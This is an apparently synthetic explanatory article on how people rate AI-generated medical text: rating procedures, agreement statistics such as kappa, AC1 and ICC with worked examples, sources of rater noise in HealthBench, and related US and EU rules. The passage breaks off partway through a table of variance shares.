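# Human review of AI-generated medical text: how reliable the raters are, and how they can be calibrated and weighted

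## Where people check medical AI text, and what the check is supposed to do

Large language models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now write a good deal of medical text. They answer health questions from the public. In hospitals and clinics, they draft replies to patients' messages to their doctors, turn recordings of visits into notes for the medical record, and condense hospital stays into discharge summaries that the next doctor will rely on. Products that write visit notes are called AI scribes. HealthDay (2026) reported that hospitals across the United States were installing them, and that in a study of five hospitals the doctors who used them most saved more than half an hour of work a day.

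AI-generated medical text can be fluent but wrong. A model may add a symptom nobody mentioned, omit one that was reported, or give advice that suits most patients but harms the one receiving it. The usual safeguard is to have a person check the text at one of two points.

Before a system goes into use, its developer, a hospital or a research group has people, called raters, score a sample of its output using a written rubric that sets out the criteria and scale. Once the system is running, a clinician reads each draft, corrects it and approves it before it enters a record or reaches a patient. This approval is called sign-off. Raters score a few dozen or a few hundred texts, which gives evidence about the drafts the system tends to produce but can't show whether a particular draft is right. A clinician signing off checks one draft in the middle of a working day, and the approval covers only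 that draft. Someone who asks a chatbot a question at home gets no sign-off, so a rating study is the only human check on those answers.

The clinician who signs a visit note has an advantage over any rater because the clinician was in the room. Paul Boyer, a psychotherapist at Kaiser Permanente in Oakland, California, told reporters that the notes from his AI scribe miss emotional tone, and that with manic patients the way they speak matters more than the words. A rater with only a transcript could hardly have caught that. Boyer corrects the notes, but safety researchers in the same HealthDay report worry that busy clinicians may not. Abridge, which makes the scribe, monitors clinicians' edits, star ratings and comments after release, so sign-off also gives the developer a second source of ratings. This feedback is hard to interpret because an unedited note may be a good note or one that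 nobody read closely.

### A rating study, step by step

Rating studies vary a lot in care and size. One, described by HealthDay, compared 11 AI scribes for a possible pilot in the Veterans Health Administration. Across five simulated scenarios, the scribes' notes were worse than notes by people, with omissions a particular concern. *A framework for human evaluation of large language models in healthcare* (Tam, Sivarajkumar and colleagues, 2024) reviews 142 earlier studies and draws from them a standard method called QUEST. It also gives the fullest worked example of the rating procedure, in which an imagined hospital system wants to choose a model to summarise emergency department notes.

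A committee first writes down the model's purpose, what it will do, who it affects and what would count as success. It then draws a sample of 130 notes, varied enough to represent the department's patients, and has the models summarise them.

Next the organisers hide where each text came from, which is called blinding. If a study compares AI answers with doctors' answers, a rater who knows which is which may mark the AI answers down, or be too impressed by them to notice errors. The emergency department example has no blinding step, but the same reasoning applies when a study compares several models and a rater has a favourite.

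The committee also produces the rubric. Its clinicians prioritize accuracy and completeness over whether the summary reflects the latest knowledge. Raters mark bias as present or absent and grade harm on an existing scale from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality. In other such studies, the most common tool is a Likert scale, a row of numbered steps from, say, "inaccurate" to "accurate".

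Tam and colleagues recommend six raters for clinical uses, but their example has seven: four physicians, two nurses and a pharmacist. The raters get two hours of training and then a trial round of ten summaries with the original records attached. They compare scores and discuss the differences, and the committee revises the guideline based on what they find. The real round then runs for two weeks. Raters should score it alone, because a score given after hearing the senior physician's opinion is not independent.

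Where the scores diverge, a panel of experts settles the disputed items. The panel may change the guideline again, in which case the raters retrain and rescore. Tam and colleagues suggest repeating this process until the raters reach consensus, for instance a Cohen's kappa of 0.7, where kappa measures agreement beyond that expected by chance. Finally, the organisers combine the scores on each dimension into a mean or a median.

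Combining the ratings in that final step can hide a serious error. Suppose six raters give a summary five out of five and the pharmacist, who has spotted a dangerous dose, gives it one. The median is 5 and the mean is about 4.4. Unless adjudication has picked up the pharmacist's rating, the combined score barely reflects the dangerous dose.

### Two doctors can agree and both be wrong

The loop in QUEST stops when the raters agree, even if they are wrong, and repeating it does not guarantee that they will be right.

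Suppose a discharge summary tells a man with diabetes to keep taking metformin, but his chart shows that the hospital stopped the drug on his third day because his kidneys were failing. Two doctors rate the summary for accuracy. Metformin is a common drug for diabetes, and the sentence reads naturally. Neither doctor opens the medication chart, and both give the summary five out of five. Their ratings agree perfectly even though the summary contains an error that could harm the patient.

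Reliability is how closely repeated ratings of the same text agree, whether they come from different raters or from one rater on different days. Validity is how closely the ratings match what they are supposed to measure, here the real errors in the summary. The doctors' ratings were reliable but not valid. Finding that out requires a reference standard, the best available determination of what is correct. In this case, a pharmacist with the chart could provide one.

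When a yes-or-no question has one right answer, disagreement between two raters sets a minimum on their average error rate, but agreement doesn't set a maximum. Suppose two raters each judge whether 100 summaries contain a serious error. Wherever they differ, exactly one of them is wrong, so if they differ on 20 summaries, at least 20 of their 200 judgments are wrong, an average error rate of at least 10%. If they agree on all 100, their error rate could be anywhere from 0% to 100%.

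Study designers can build in a reference standard from the start. In a second example from Tam and colleagues, on sorting emergency patients by urgency, triage experts first decide every case without seeing the model's output. Three physicians and three nurses, none of them among those experts, then compare the model's decisions with the experts' and with their own. The raters' judgments can then be checked against the experts' decisions. However, this design requires a second group of qualified people, who are scarce, and the experts may be mistaken.

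### What "calibration" can mean

The word calibration turns up constantly in this field, with three meanings that are easy to run together.

Organisers of rating studies mostly use "calibration" to mean getting raters to match one another, so that a score of three from the pharmacist means the same as a three from a junior doctor. The training, trial round and rewritten guideline in the QUEST example all serve that purpose. The two doctors who passed the metformin sentence were already well calibrated in this sense.

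An engineer calibrates a scale by putting a known weight on it. Organisers can similarly match raters to a reference standard by giving them texts whose errors are already known and counting what each rater misses. If the metformin summary had been one of those texts, both doctors would have learned something about their habit of not opening the chart, and the organisers would have learned that the panel's agreement was weaker evidence than it seemed.

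In psychology and forecasting, calibration is how well a person's confidence matches their accuracy. Of the judgments a well-calibrated doctor feels 90% sure about, about 90% are correct. A rater can be well calibrated without being skilled. One who feels 60% sure each time and is right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated but not accurate enough to be much use. This kind of calibration matters a great deal at sign-off, because how certain clinicians feel largely determines whether they open the chart at all.

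### What studies usually do

Few studies come close to the QUEST procedure. The most recent survey of practice, *The Reliability of Human Evaluation of Large Language Models in Health Care* (Yang, Ko and Woo, 2026), covers 71 studies, published up to July 2025, in which people judged the output of language models. ("Reliability" here means how far the AI's answers deserve trust, not how far raters agree.) Of these, 26 concern clinical uses, such as supporting a doctor's decision, and 45 concern public health uses, mainly information for patients. All but one tested ChatGPT. Studies of clinical documentation appear only in 2025, so the survey mainly describes the rating of answers to questions. Far fewer studies evaluate the notes and summaries that clinicians sign every day.

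Across the 71 studies, raters scored six qualities: accuracy, relevance, completeness, clarity, safety and consistency. They scored accuracy most often, in 56 studies. They assessed safety in some form in 18, but judged whether a response might do harm in only 12, two of which were among the 26 clinical studies. This is odd if the purpose is to protect patients. An accuracy score can stand in for a harm score only if inaccuracies are about equally dangerous, and a wrong dose is more dangerous than a wrong publication date.

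In 51 of the studies, the raters were all clinicians from a single specialty. Panels were small, with one or two raters in 22 studies, three to five in 25, and six or more in 21. The number was unclear in the rest. A study with only one rater provides no evidence on agreement between raters. Nine studies, all in public health, mixed clinicians with patients, students or other lay people. Yang and colleagues also noted that some raters scored things outside their expertise, as when clinicians judged how comprehensible or empathetic an answer would be to a patient.

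Most studies used either a Likert scale, typically with five points, or a rubric that the researchers had created for the study. Only two relied solely on a validated questionnaire, meaning one that earlier research had tested. Five did not define the qualities they scored. Studies also used the same label for different qualities, with "usefulness" meaning relevance in one, completeness in another and clarity in a third. The limitation that studies reported most often was the subjectivity of the raters, which some attributed to insufficient training.

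The older QUEST review reports similar findings for the first wave of studies. Most had people rate 100 outputs or fewer. Studies of tools to support clinical decisions, where a mistake can reach a patient fastest, had the smallest panels, with a median of two raters, and a median of 22 outputs. Tam and colleagues suspect that qualified raters for this work are hard to find and expensive. Of the 142 studies, 41 stated that they blinded their raters, 20 did not blind them, and 80 gave no information. Five measured agreement between raters with Cohen's kappa and three with the intraclass correlation. Some of the framework's own recommendations are based on these earlier studies. Its recommended sample size of 130 is the 75th percentile of the sizes they used, and was not calculated from how many outputs raters must read to catch a rare but serious error.

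### Human review in the law

Legislators and regulators nevertheless give human review considerable weight. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively in use. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, override its output, and stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. These duties do not apply yet, because an amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July 2026 deferred many of the high-risk rules, as National Law Review reported. For AI embedded in products, including medical devices, the new date is 2 August 2028, according to Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules*. In the United States, human review can keep software from counting as a medical device. A 2016 statute excludes decision support software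 that meets four conditions, and FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) is the current guidance on it. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) gives one condition as that the software be intended to let a professional "independently review the basis for the recommendations" and not rely primarily on them. The condition does not require proof that doctors actually do this review. When FDA judges whether such review is possible, it considers how urgent the decision is and how automated the software is, as National Law Review noted.

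Another US body, the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), runs a certification programme for the software in which clinicians read and sign their records. In December 2025 ONC proposed to drop its requirement for safety-enhanced design, under which developers test their products with doctors and nurses and report the results. The final rule, ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), was published on 28 October 2026, takes effect on 28 December and is milder than the proposal. National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* reports that ONC kept the requirement as an attestation, a declaration by the developer, but removed the final user testing and the reporting. ONC also ended the duty to give clinicians background information on decision support tools, such as how developers built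 and tested a predictive model. Officials had argued that few clinicians looked at this information, while the American Hospital Association called it critical to trust and patient safety. According to Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026), many of the dropped capabilities will now depend on what hospitals can secure by contract. The rule removed little that governed AI scribes. In May 2026 Raj Ratwani, who studies how people interact with technology at the hospital group MedStar Health, told reporters that no federal safeguard existed to vet them.

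## How agreement between raters is measured

In the QUEST procedure, organisers train raters until a measure of their agreement is high enough. The several measures in use can give very different results for the same ratings. In the example below, two doctors judge 100 answers, and their agreement is 0.29 by one formula and 0.91 by another.

### Agreement on categories

Raw agreement is the share of texts that two raters put in the same category, such as "safe" or "unsafe". It is the easiest figure to understand, but some agreement happens by chance. Two people who labelled texts by tossing a coin would agree on about half of them.

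Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen published in 1960, corrects for luck. If P is the raw agreement and C is the agreement expected by chance, then

κ = (P − C) / (1 − C)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the agreement chance would produce, and a negative value means less agreement than chance. Researchers calculate C, the agreement expected by chance, by assuming that each rater assigns labels at random in the proportions that rater actually used. If one doctor calls 10% of answers unsafe and another calls 20% unsafe, by chance they would both say unsafe for 2% of answers (0.1 × 0.2) and both say safe for 72% (0.9 × 0.8), so C is 0.74. Kappa is suited to two raters who sort the same texts into unordered categories.

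Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix (2025), in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, find kappa easier to interpret in terms of disagreement. A kappa of 0.7 means the raters disagreed 30% as often as they would have by chance.

Cohen introduced weighted kappa in 1968 for ordered categories, such as the points on a Likert scale. Ordinary kappa treats a four against a five as a complete disagreement, the same as a one against a five. Weighted kappa counts larger gaps more heavily. Researchers often square the distance, so a gap of one point counts as 1 and a gap of four points as 16. They then add up the squared gaps, divide by the total expected by chance, and subtract the result from 1. These weights depend only on distance, so a one against a two counts as little as a four against a five, even if the rubric defines one as "dangerous" and two as "needs editing".

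Krippendorff's alpha uses the same idea for any number of raters and any kind of scale:

α = 1 − D / E

Here D is the average disagreement between ratings of the same text, and E is the average disagreement between any two ratings drawn from the whole pool. Disagreement is 0 or 1 for a yes-or-no question and usually the squared difference for scores. Geijer, Båth and Wessman (2025) point out in *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* that alpha also works when some ratings are missing. This is useful in large evaluations, where few raters read everything.

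The statistician Kilem Gwet designed AC1 for cases in which one category is much more common than the other. Its formula has the same form as kappa's but uses a different C. For two categories, the C in AC1 is 2q(1 − q), where q is the average share of texts that the raters call unsafe. As unsafe answers become rarer, C approaches 1 in kappa but 0 in AC1. A related coefficient, AC2, covers ordered scales.

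Finally, researchers can calculate agreement on a single category. If a is the number of texts that both raters call unsafe and s is the number that only one of them does, their agreement on unsafe texts is 2a / (2a + s). This is the chance that when one rater calls a text unsafe, the other does too.

### Two doctors and 100 answers

Suppose two doctors judge whether each of 100 answers is safe. They agree that 90 are safe and 2 are unsafe. The first doctor alone rates 4 others unsafe, and the second alone rates the remaining 4 unsafe.

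The doctors agree on 92 of the 100 answers, so raw agreement is 0.92. Each rates 6 answers unsafe and 94 safe. Chance agreement for kappa is 0.06 × 0.06 + 0.94 × 0.94, or 0.887, so kappa is (0.92 − 0.887) / (1 − 0.887), or 0.29. Alpha is also 0.29. Chance agreement for AC1 is 2 × 0.06 × 0.94, or 0.113, so AC1 is (0.92 − 0.113) / (1 − 0.113), or 0.91. Both doctors rate 2 answers unsafe and they disagree on 8, so agreement on unsafe answers is (2 × 2) / (2 × 2 + 8), or 0.33.

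If the doctors still split on 8 answers but agree that 46 are safe and 46 are unsafe, raw agreement is still 0.92. Chance agreement falls to 0.5, however, and kappa rises to 0.84, only because the mix of safe and unsafe ratings has changed.

In a third case, each doctor again calls 6 answers unsafe, but never the same ones, so they agree on 88 safe answers and no unsafe ones.

| | Unsafe answers rare | Equal numbers | Unsafe answers rare, none in common |
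|---|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| Kappa | 0.29 | 0.84 | −0.06 |
| Alpha | 0.29 | 0.84 | −0.06 |
| AC1 | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| Agreement on unsafe answers | 0.33 | 0.92 | 0 |

Statisticians call the combination of high raw agreement and low kappa the kappa paradox, and they disagree about how to handle it. *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet’s Chance Agreement Model* summarises the critics' objection that kappa assumes raters might be guessing on every text. If nearly all the answers are safe and both doctors can see that, their agreement reflects skill, but kappa counts it as chance. AC1 avoids this problem, but Vanbelle and colleagues report the criticism that its formula oddly compares observed agreement with expected disagreement. In the last column of the table, two doctors who never identify the same dangerous answer still get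 an AC1 of 0.86.

When ratings are meant to catch rare dangerous answers, agreement on unsafe answers is the most relevant measure. When one of these doctors flags an answer as unsafe, the other has flagged it only one time in three. Raw agreement and AC1 are high because neither doctor flagged the other 90 answers. Kappa gives roughly the right impression here, but it is harder to interpret because it also changes with the mix of safe and unsafe answers. Agreement on unsafe answers still doesn't show which doctor is right. If all ten answers flagged by either doctor are dangerous, each doctor missed four. If only the two flagged by both are dangerous, each doctor raised four false alarms and missed no dangerous answers among the ten.

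The formulas also give different results in real audits, though the gap can be much smaller than in this example. *Rater Dependence in Emergency Department Catheter-Appropriateness Audits* (2026) compares raters' decisions on whether a given reason for a catheter applied to a given patient. One rater matched the senior rater on 91.2% of 1,170 decisions, with a kappa of 0.63 and an AC1 of 0.885. This rater accepted 82% of the reasons that the senior rater accepted.

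Rare events also make estimates of agreement imprecise. In the example, agreement on unsafe answers depends on ten answers. The 95% confidence interval for the kappa of 0.29, calculated by the method Vanbelle and colleagues describe, runs from about −0.07 to 0.65, so 100 answers are too few to tell chance agreement from fairly good agreement.

### Agreement on scores

When raters give scores, most researchers use the intraclass correlation, or ICC. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, start from a simple model in which each score is the sum of four parts: the overall average, the quality of the text, the leniency of the rater, and noise. Let Q, L and N be the variances of the last three, that is, how widely each of them spreads. Then

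ICC for absolute agreement = Q / (Q + L + N)

ICC for consistency = Q / (Q + N)

Absolute agreement is the right choice if the score itself matters, as when a hospital accepts only summaries that score four or more. Consistency is enough if the scores are used only for ranking, as when a committee is choosing the best of five models. Both formulas assume that the same raters score every text. When different texts have different raters, researchers use an older version, the one-way ICC, which cannot separate differences in raters' leniency from noise.

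These formulas apply to one rater's scores. If a study averages the scores of k raters, leniency and noise partly cancel out, and the ICC for absolute agreement rises to Q / (Q + (L + N) / k). In *A Guideline of Selecting and Reporting Intraclass Correlation Coefficients for Reliability Research*, Koo and Li (2016) advise choosing between the single-rater and averaged ICC based on how people will use the scores. At sign-off a single clinician reads the draft, so the single-rater ICC is the relevant one, even if the study used five raters.

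Bland-Altman limits show the disagreement between two raters in points. Researchers subtract one rater's score from the other's for every text, then set the limits 1.96 standard deviations above and below the average difference. If the differences roughly follow a bell curve, about 95% of them fall within these limits. For example, if one doctor scores 1 point higher on average on a 24-point rubric and the differences have a standard deviation of 1.5, the limits are about −1.9 and 3.9. A reader can then judge whether a gap of nearly 4 points would change a decision. The method suits total scores better than ratings on a five-point scale, where the differences take only a few values. Geijer and colleagues recommend it for describing the data but warn against using it to draw conclusions about a wider population.

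### Lenient raters and negative values

A steady difference in leniency between raters affects some of these measures much more than others. Suppose a strict doctor scores four answers 2, 2, 3 and 3, and a lenient doctor scores the same answers 4, 4, 5 and 5. Because the gap is always two points, the ICC for consistency is at its maximum of 1, but the ICC for absolute agreement is 0.14. If the pass mark is four, the lenient doctor passes every answer and the strict doctor passes none.

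Alpha for these scores is 1 − 4 / 2.86, or −0.40. The 4 is the squared difference between the two scores for each answer. The 2.86 is the average squared difference between two scores drawn at random from all eight, which is smaller because many such pairs come from the same doctor. The doctors ranked the answers identically, but someone who saw only this alpha might conclude that they had ranked them in opposite order.

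The one-way ICC behaves similarly. Liljequist and colleagues show that it falls below zero when differences in leniency, divided by the number of raters, exceed the real differences between texts (L / k > Q). They also note that a negative value can occur by chance in a small sample. A reader who sees a negative alpha should therefore check each rater's average score first.

Leniency also affects agreement on yes-or-no judgments. Vanbelle and colleagues use a hypothetical example in which five obstetricians classify 20 recordings of a baby's heartbeat. Four each call between 30% and 45% abnormal, and the fifth calls 60% abnormal. The average raw agreement between pairs is 73%, with a kappa of 0.45. Without the fifth obstetrician, these rise to 88% and 0.75. One severe rater can make a whole panel look unreliable, and readers can't tell from an overall figure that one person is responsible,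 or whether that person is overcautious or the only one to have noticed something.

### Cut-offs

Researchers often describe these numbers in words. For kappa, most use the bands that Landis and Koch proposed in 1977: up to 0.20 is slight agreement, 0.21 to 0.40 fair, 0.41 to 0.60 moderate, 0.61 to 0.80 substantial, and anything higher almost perfect. *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* notes that Landis and Koch acknowledged the bands were arbitrary. For the ICC, Koo and Li call values below 0.5 poor, 0.5 to 0.75 moderate, 0.75 to 0.9 good and above 0.9 excellent, but they stress that no standard values exist. They apply these labels to the whole confidence interval, so an ICC with an interval from 0.72 to 0.84 is "moderate to good".

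Vanbelle and colleagues advise against using the Landis and Koch labels at all. How much agreement is enough depends on what the ratings are for, and researchers often apply bands made for kappa to other statistics. In the 100-answer example, the same judgments would be "fair" by kappa and "almost perfect" by AC1. The kappa of 0.7 that Tam and colleagues suggest as a stopping point is also a convention. Two doctors who agree on 92% of their judgments could fall below it when unsafe answers are rare but exceed it when safe and unsafe answers are equally common.

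### Comparing published figures

Two recent studies of medical AI report very high agreement between raters. In one, *Language-Specific Differences in Large Language Model Diagnostic Reasoning*, Magdziarz Ibrahim-El-Nur, Kaczmarek and colleagues (2026) gave six models 30 written patient cases in English and Polish. Two physicians scored the 360 responses out of 24. The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) was 0.972 for one rater and 0.986 for the mean of two. Kappa was 0.980 for whether the model had correctly decided if the patient needed hospital care, and weighted kappa was 0.931 for the final diagnosis.

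The two physicians gave different totals to 125 of the 360 responses, about a third, despite an ICC of 0.97. Most of these differences were one or two points, but 18 ranged from three to eight and were settled by a third physician. The ICC was still high because the responses varied so much in quality. Typical totals ranged from about 9 for the weakest combination of model and language to about 23 for the strongest, so differences of a point or two had little effect on it.

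The ICC depends on how much the texts vary in quality, as well as on how accurate the rater is. Suppose a rater's errors have a standard deviation of one point. If the true quality of the texts has a standard deviation of six points, the ICC is 36 / (36 + 1), or 0.97. If the texts are more similar, with a standard deviation of one point, the ICC is 1 / (1 + 1), or 0.5, even though the rater is equally accurate. It is therefore risky to apply an ICC from a study of many models, good and bad, to a hospital that uses one good model, where the drafts differ much less.

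The physicians in the vignette study also had an answer key for every case, which listed the acceptable diagnoses, the findings for and against each, the tests required and the final diagnosis. Their agreement is good evidence that two people can apply such a key in the same way, but little evidence of how much they would agree on a new patient without one. Any mistake in the key would also have led them both to the same wrong score.

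In the other study with high figures, *Large Language Models Versus Physicians in Traditional Chinese Medicine* (2026), Xie, Tang and colleagues had five senior specialists score reports on 60 outpatient cases without knowing whether a doctor or one of 16 AI models had written them. The ICC ranged from 0.748 to 0.940 across nine aspects of the reports, but these figures are for the mean of five raters. Applying the formula above in reverse gives about 0.37 to 0.76 for a single specialist, well below the 0.972 in the vignette study. Comparing the published figures directly would therefore greatly understate the difference.

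The specialists agreed more closely on the AI reports than on the doctors' reports in most aspects. For prescriptions, the ICC was 0.903 for AI reports and 0.668 for doctors' reports. A wider range of quality among the AI reports is a more likely explanation than the AI text being easier to judge, because the ICC tends to be higher when the items rated differ more. The doctors probably differed less from each other than the models did. Some models beat the doctors and others failed badly, including BianCang, which gave the same diagnosis in 42 of its 60 reports.

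The figures for instructions on how to take the medicine show the same pattern. The ICC was 0.645 for AI reports and 0.643 for doctors' reports, but 0.748 for all reports together. Merging the two groups didn't change any ratings, but it widened the range of scores, because several models had scored more than a point above the doctors on this aspect.

Agreement was much lower in a study that asked for a more open judgment. Afrasyab (2026), in *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, cut off the second half of the user's last message in health conversations and had four AI models reply. Two independent clinicians then judged 50 of the replies. A reply passed if it acknowledged that information was missing, expressed suitable uncertainty or asked a question. The clinicians agreed on 74% of the replies, with a kappa of 0.47 and an AC1 of 0.50. (Psychiatrists in a study described in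 the next section agreed less still.)

Most of the disagreement between the two clinicians came from a difference in leniency. One passed 52% of the replies and the other 70%, which implies that the more lenient one gave the pass in 11 of the 13 disputed cases. With pass rates that far apart, kappa could not have exceeded 0.63 even if the lenient clinician had passed everything the strict one did. Afrasyab attributes part of the modest kappa to the large share of passes, but that can't be the main reason, since AC1 is hardly any higher and the clinicians disagreed on one reply in four. The choice of raters also mattered. Afrasyab, also a physician, rated the same replies and agreed with the stricter clinician on 47 of 50, a kappa of 0.88, so a study with only those two raters would have reported excellent agreement.

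Some studies report agreement within one point, which is a looser standard than it sounds. Two people who picked scores from one to five at random would be within one point of each other 52% of the time. If both used only fours and fives, as raters of fluent text may well do, they would always be within one point. Different measures of agreement can also give very different results for the same data. *Digital Tooth Colour Acquisition*, a comparison of two dental devices, found that the devices matched exactly on a quarter of teeth and came within one shade on about half, while kappa was close to zero.

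To compare agreement in two studies, a reader needs at least the formula each study used to calculate it, the number of raters behind each score, the spread of the scores and each rater's average. For yes-or-no judgments, the full table of counts is better, because the reader can calculate the other figures from it.

### Errors that every rater missed

All these formulas use only the raters' labels, so if a dangerous answer is among the 90 that both doctors called safe, it counts as an agreement and raises the score. Suppose the first doctor becomes more careful and spots one such answer, while the second still passes it. The review has improved, but raw agreement falls from 0.92 to 0.91, kappa from 0.29 to 0.26, and agreement on unsafe answers from 0.33 to 0.31.

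The Chinese medicine study shows why researchers need to examine the AI's output as well as its ratings, since an ICC measures only how well raters agree. The specialists scored consistently, and they scored the best models above the doctors. Xie and colleagues then compared the prescriptions herb by herb and found that most of the leading models prescribed more ingredients and higher total doses than the doctors did. Some prescriptions contained material from protected or endangered animals, such as pangolin scales. In one kidney case, GPT-5 added a heart rhythm disorder and a history of blood-thinning treatment that the doctors' reports did not mention.

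The overlap between two raters can give a rough estimate of how many errors both missed, under strong assumptions. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in a similar way, by marking the fish from one catch and counting how many of them turn up in a second. Suppose that all ten answers flagged by either doctor are unsafe, and that each doctor's chance of noticing an error doesn't depend on whether the other noticed it. Each doctor found 6 unsafe answers, and 2 of these were the same, so the estimated total is 6 × 6 / 2, or 18. That would leave 8 unsafe answers among the 90 that both doctors passed.

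The second assumption is the weak one. Both doctors who passed the metformin sentence missed the error because neither had opened the medication chart. When raters miss errors for the same reason, the calculation gives too low a number. To find those errors, someone has to check the answers that everyone passed against the patient's records.

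## Where disagreement comes from: the rater, the criterion, the case or the standard of care

Suppose two doctors rate a discharge summary for completeness, and one gives it a three and the other a five. The doctor who gave the three may be stricter. The rubric may not explain what "complete" covers, so one doctor marks the summary down for a missing follow-up date and the other doesn't. The summary may be so vague that nobody can tell whether it mentions follow-up. Or the doctors may have trained in hospitals with different rules about who arranges follow-up. Researchers can't tell which of these happened from two scores. They need many ratings from many people, and ideally some from the same person rating the same text twice.

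### Level, pattern and occasion noise

The usual terms come from *Noise* (Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, 2021), a book about professional judgments that vary when they should match. Level noise is the spread in people's average judgments, which the previous section called leniency. Pattern noise is the disagreement about particular cases that remains after allowing for those averages. For example, one doctor may mark answers down for vague drug instructions and another for a brusque tone, so they rank the same answers differently even if their average scores are identical. Occasion noise is variation in one person's judgment of the same thing at different times, because of tiredness, hurry or mood.

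In *Noise*, a short summary of the book of the same name, Sibony and Sunstein use criminal sentencing as an example. In one study, the average sentence was seven years, and the sentences of two randomly chosen judges differed by 3.5 years. Some judges are harsher in general, but judges also differ over which offenders deserve harsher sentences. Sibony and Sunstein think this second kind of difference, called pattern noise, is often the largest of the three kinds of noise and reflects people's values.

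Wahid, Fuller and Fuentes (2024), in *Precision in the Face of Noise*, give the arithmetic in an article for cancer doctors:

system noise² = level noise² + pattern noise²

mean squared error = bias² + system noise²

Here system noise is the total variation between professionals, and bias is the average error they share. Wahid and colleagues count occasion noise as part of pattern noise. Because the terms are squared, the larger one has a disproportionate effect. If level noise is 0.6 points on a five-point scale and pattern noise is 0.8, system noise is 1.0, and removing every difference in leniency would only reduce it to 0.8. The second formula assumes that each case has a true score, which is doubtful for some qualities that raters judge.

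In the ICC formulas of the previous section, L is level noise squared, while N combines pattern and occasion noise. *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (2025) sets out a fuller model, in which a rating is the sum of an overall average, the quality of the item rated, the rater's leniency, the rater's particular reaction to that item, and random error. If each rater scores each text only once, the last two terms are impossible to separate. A doctor who gives an answer an unexpectedly low score may have a lasting objection to it, or may have scored it higher on another day.

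Doctors vary in all these ways in ordinary practice. Dlugos, Mazwi and colleagues (2025), in *Noise is an underrecognized problem in medical decision making*, found level noise in 8 of 14 studies of doctors' decisions and pattern noise in 7. In one of the 14, surgeons gave opinions on the same 19 test cases twice. For 12 of the cases, at least a fifth of the opinions reversed the second time.

### One rater, two readings

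Some of the disagreement between raters arises because individual raters score the same text differently on different occasions. In *Challenges of Generative AI Human Validation Models in Health Scenarios* (Reis and colleagues, 2025), five raters marked AI-generated text for seven types of error, and two of them scored a set of texts twice. For one error type, instructions that could lead someone to use a medicine incorrectly, the kappa between the first rater's two sets of answers was 0.34 on 48 texts (95% confidence interval 0.13 to 0.60). The other rater's kappa was 0.62 on 46 texts, but its interval ran from 0 to 1, so the estimate is too imprecise to be very informative.

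All five raters also scored a shared set of 27 texts. On the same type of error, the first rater's kappas with the other four ranged from 0.40 to 0.68. Taken at face value, the first rater agreed more with each colleague than with themselves. The intervals are wide and the sets of texts differed in size, so the ordering could be due to chance. Even so, a researcher who saw only the kappa of 0.40 might have attributed it to different clinical opinions, when at least one of the two raters didn't have a stable opinion.

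When judging dangerous instructions, the first rater also changed more answers in one direction than the other. A McNemar test, which checks whether switches from yes to no are about as common as switches from no to yes, gave a p-value of 0.004. The rater had become stricter or more lenient between the two readings, which is more like a drifting standard than random carelessness. The same rater was very consistent on whether essential information was missing, with a kappa of 0.90. The rater's total scores hid most of the problem because they differed by only about 5% on average between the readings.

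### Sixty thousand judgments by 186 physicians

A far larger set of ratings comes from HealthBench, a test of medical AI that OpenAI released in 2025. Physicians read a health conversation, an AI's answer and one criterion, then marked the criterion as met or not met. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 such judgments by 186 physicians. The judgments covered 34 criteria and 29,511 cases, where a case is one combination of conversation, answer and criterion. Physicians marked the criterion as met 77% of the time and disagreed on 22.5% of cases. Since 94.1% of the cases had exactly two physicians, nearly every disagreement was between one physician and one other.

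Borgohain and Mariathas then split the variance in the judgments by source. The physician's identity explained 2.4%, the criterion explained 15.8%, and neither explained the remaining 81.8%.

The 2.4% means that physicians were about equally lenient overall. It corresponds to a standard deviation of 6.6 percentage points, so if the average physician passes 76% of cases, most pass between about 69% and 82%. Borgohain and Mariathas identified seven physicians with unusual rating habits, but removing their votes lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points.

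The criterion mattered more for whether an answer passed than for whether physicians agreed about it. Most of the 15.8% arises because some criteria are harder for an AI to meet. Borgohain and Mariathas found that the criterion explained only 3.6% to 6.9% of the disagreement itself. Physicians disagreed most often on criteria about seeking context (30.0% of cases) and least often on those about hedging (19.2%).

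### What the 81.8% contains

Borgohain and Mariathas interpret the residual as pattern noise plus occasion noise and conclude that disagreement is overwhelmingly specific to the case. This reading goes too far because their model has no term for the case.

In a hypothetical study with one criterion and 100 answers, half good and half bad, every physician passes the good answers and fails the bad ones, so they never disagree. Differences between physicians explain none of the variance in the judgments because all the physicians are equally lenient. Differences between criteria explain none because there is only one criterion. All the variance is therefore residual, even though it consists entirely of real differences in quality that every physician saw.

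The HealthBench residual also contains such differences, and the published figures allow a rough estimate of their size. Two physicians who judged the same case disagreed about 22% of the time. If 77% of judgments are "met", two physicians judging at random would disagree 2 × 0.77 × 0.23, or 35.4%, of the time. Kappa is therefore about 1 − 0.22 / 0.354, or 0.38. For yes-or-no judgments, kappa is also roughly the share of the variance that two physicians have in common, so about 38% of the variance reflects agreement and 62% disagreement. The criterion accounts for at most 15.8 of the 38 points of agreement, which leaves at least 22 in the residual.

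One of the paper's stated limitations changes the picture again. When Borgohain and Mariathas let each physician be strict on some criteria and lenient on others, this new term took about half of the criterion's share. Putting these figures together gives an approximate breakdown:

| Source of variance in the judgments | Rough share |
|---|---|
| Some criteria are harder to meet than others | 8% |
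| Some answers are better than others on the same criterion | 30% |
| Some physicians are more lenient overall | 2% |
| Physicians are strict about different criteria | 8% |
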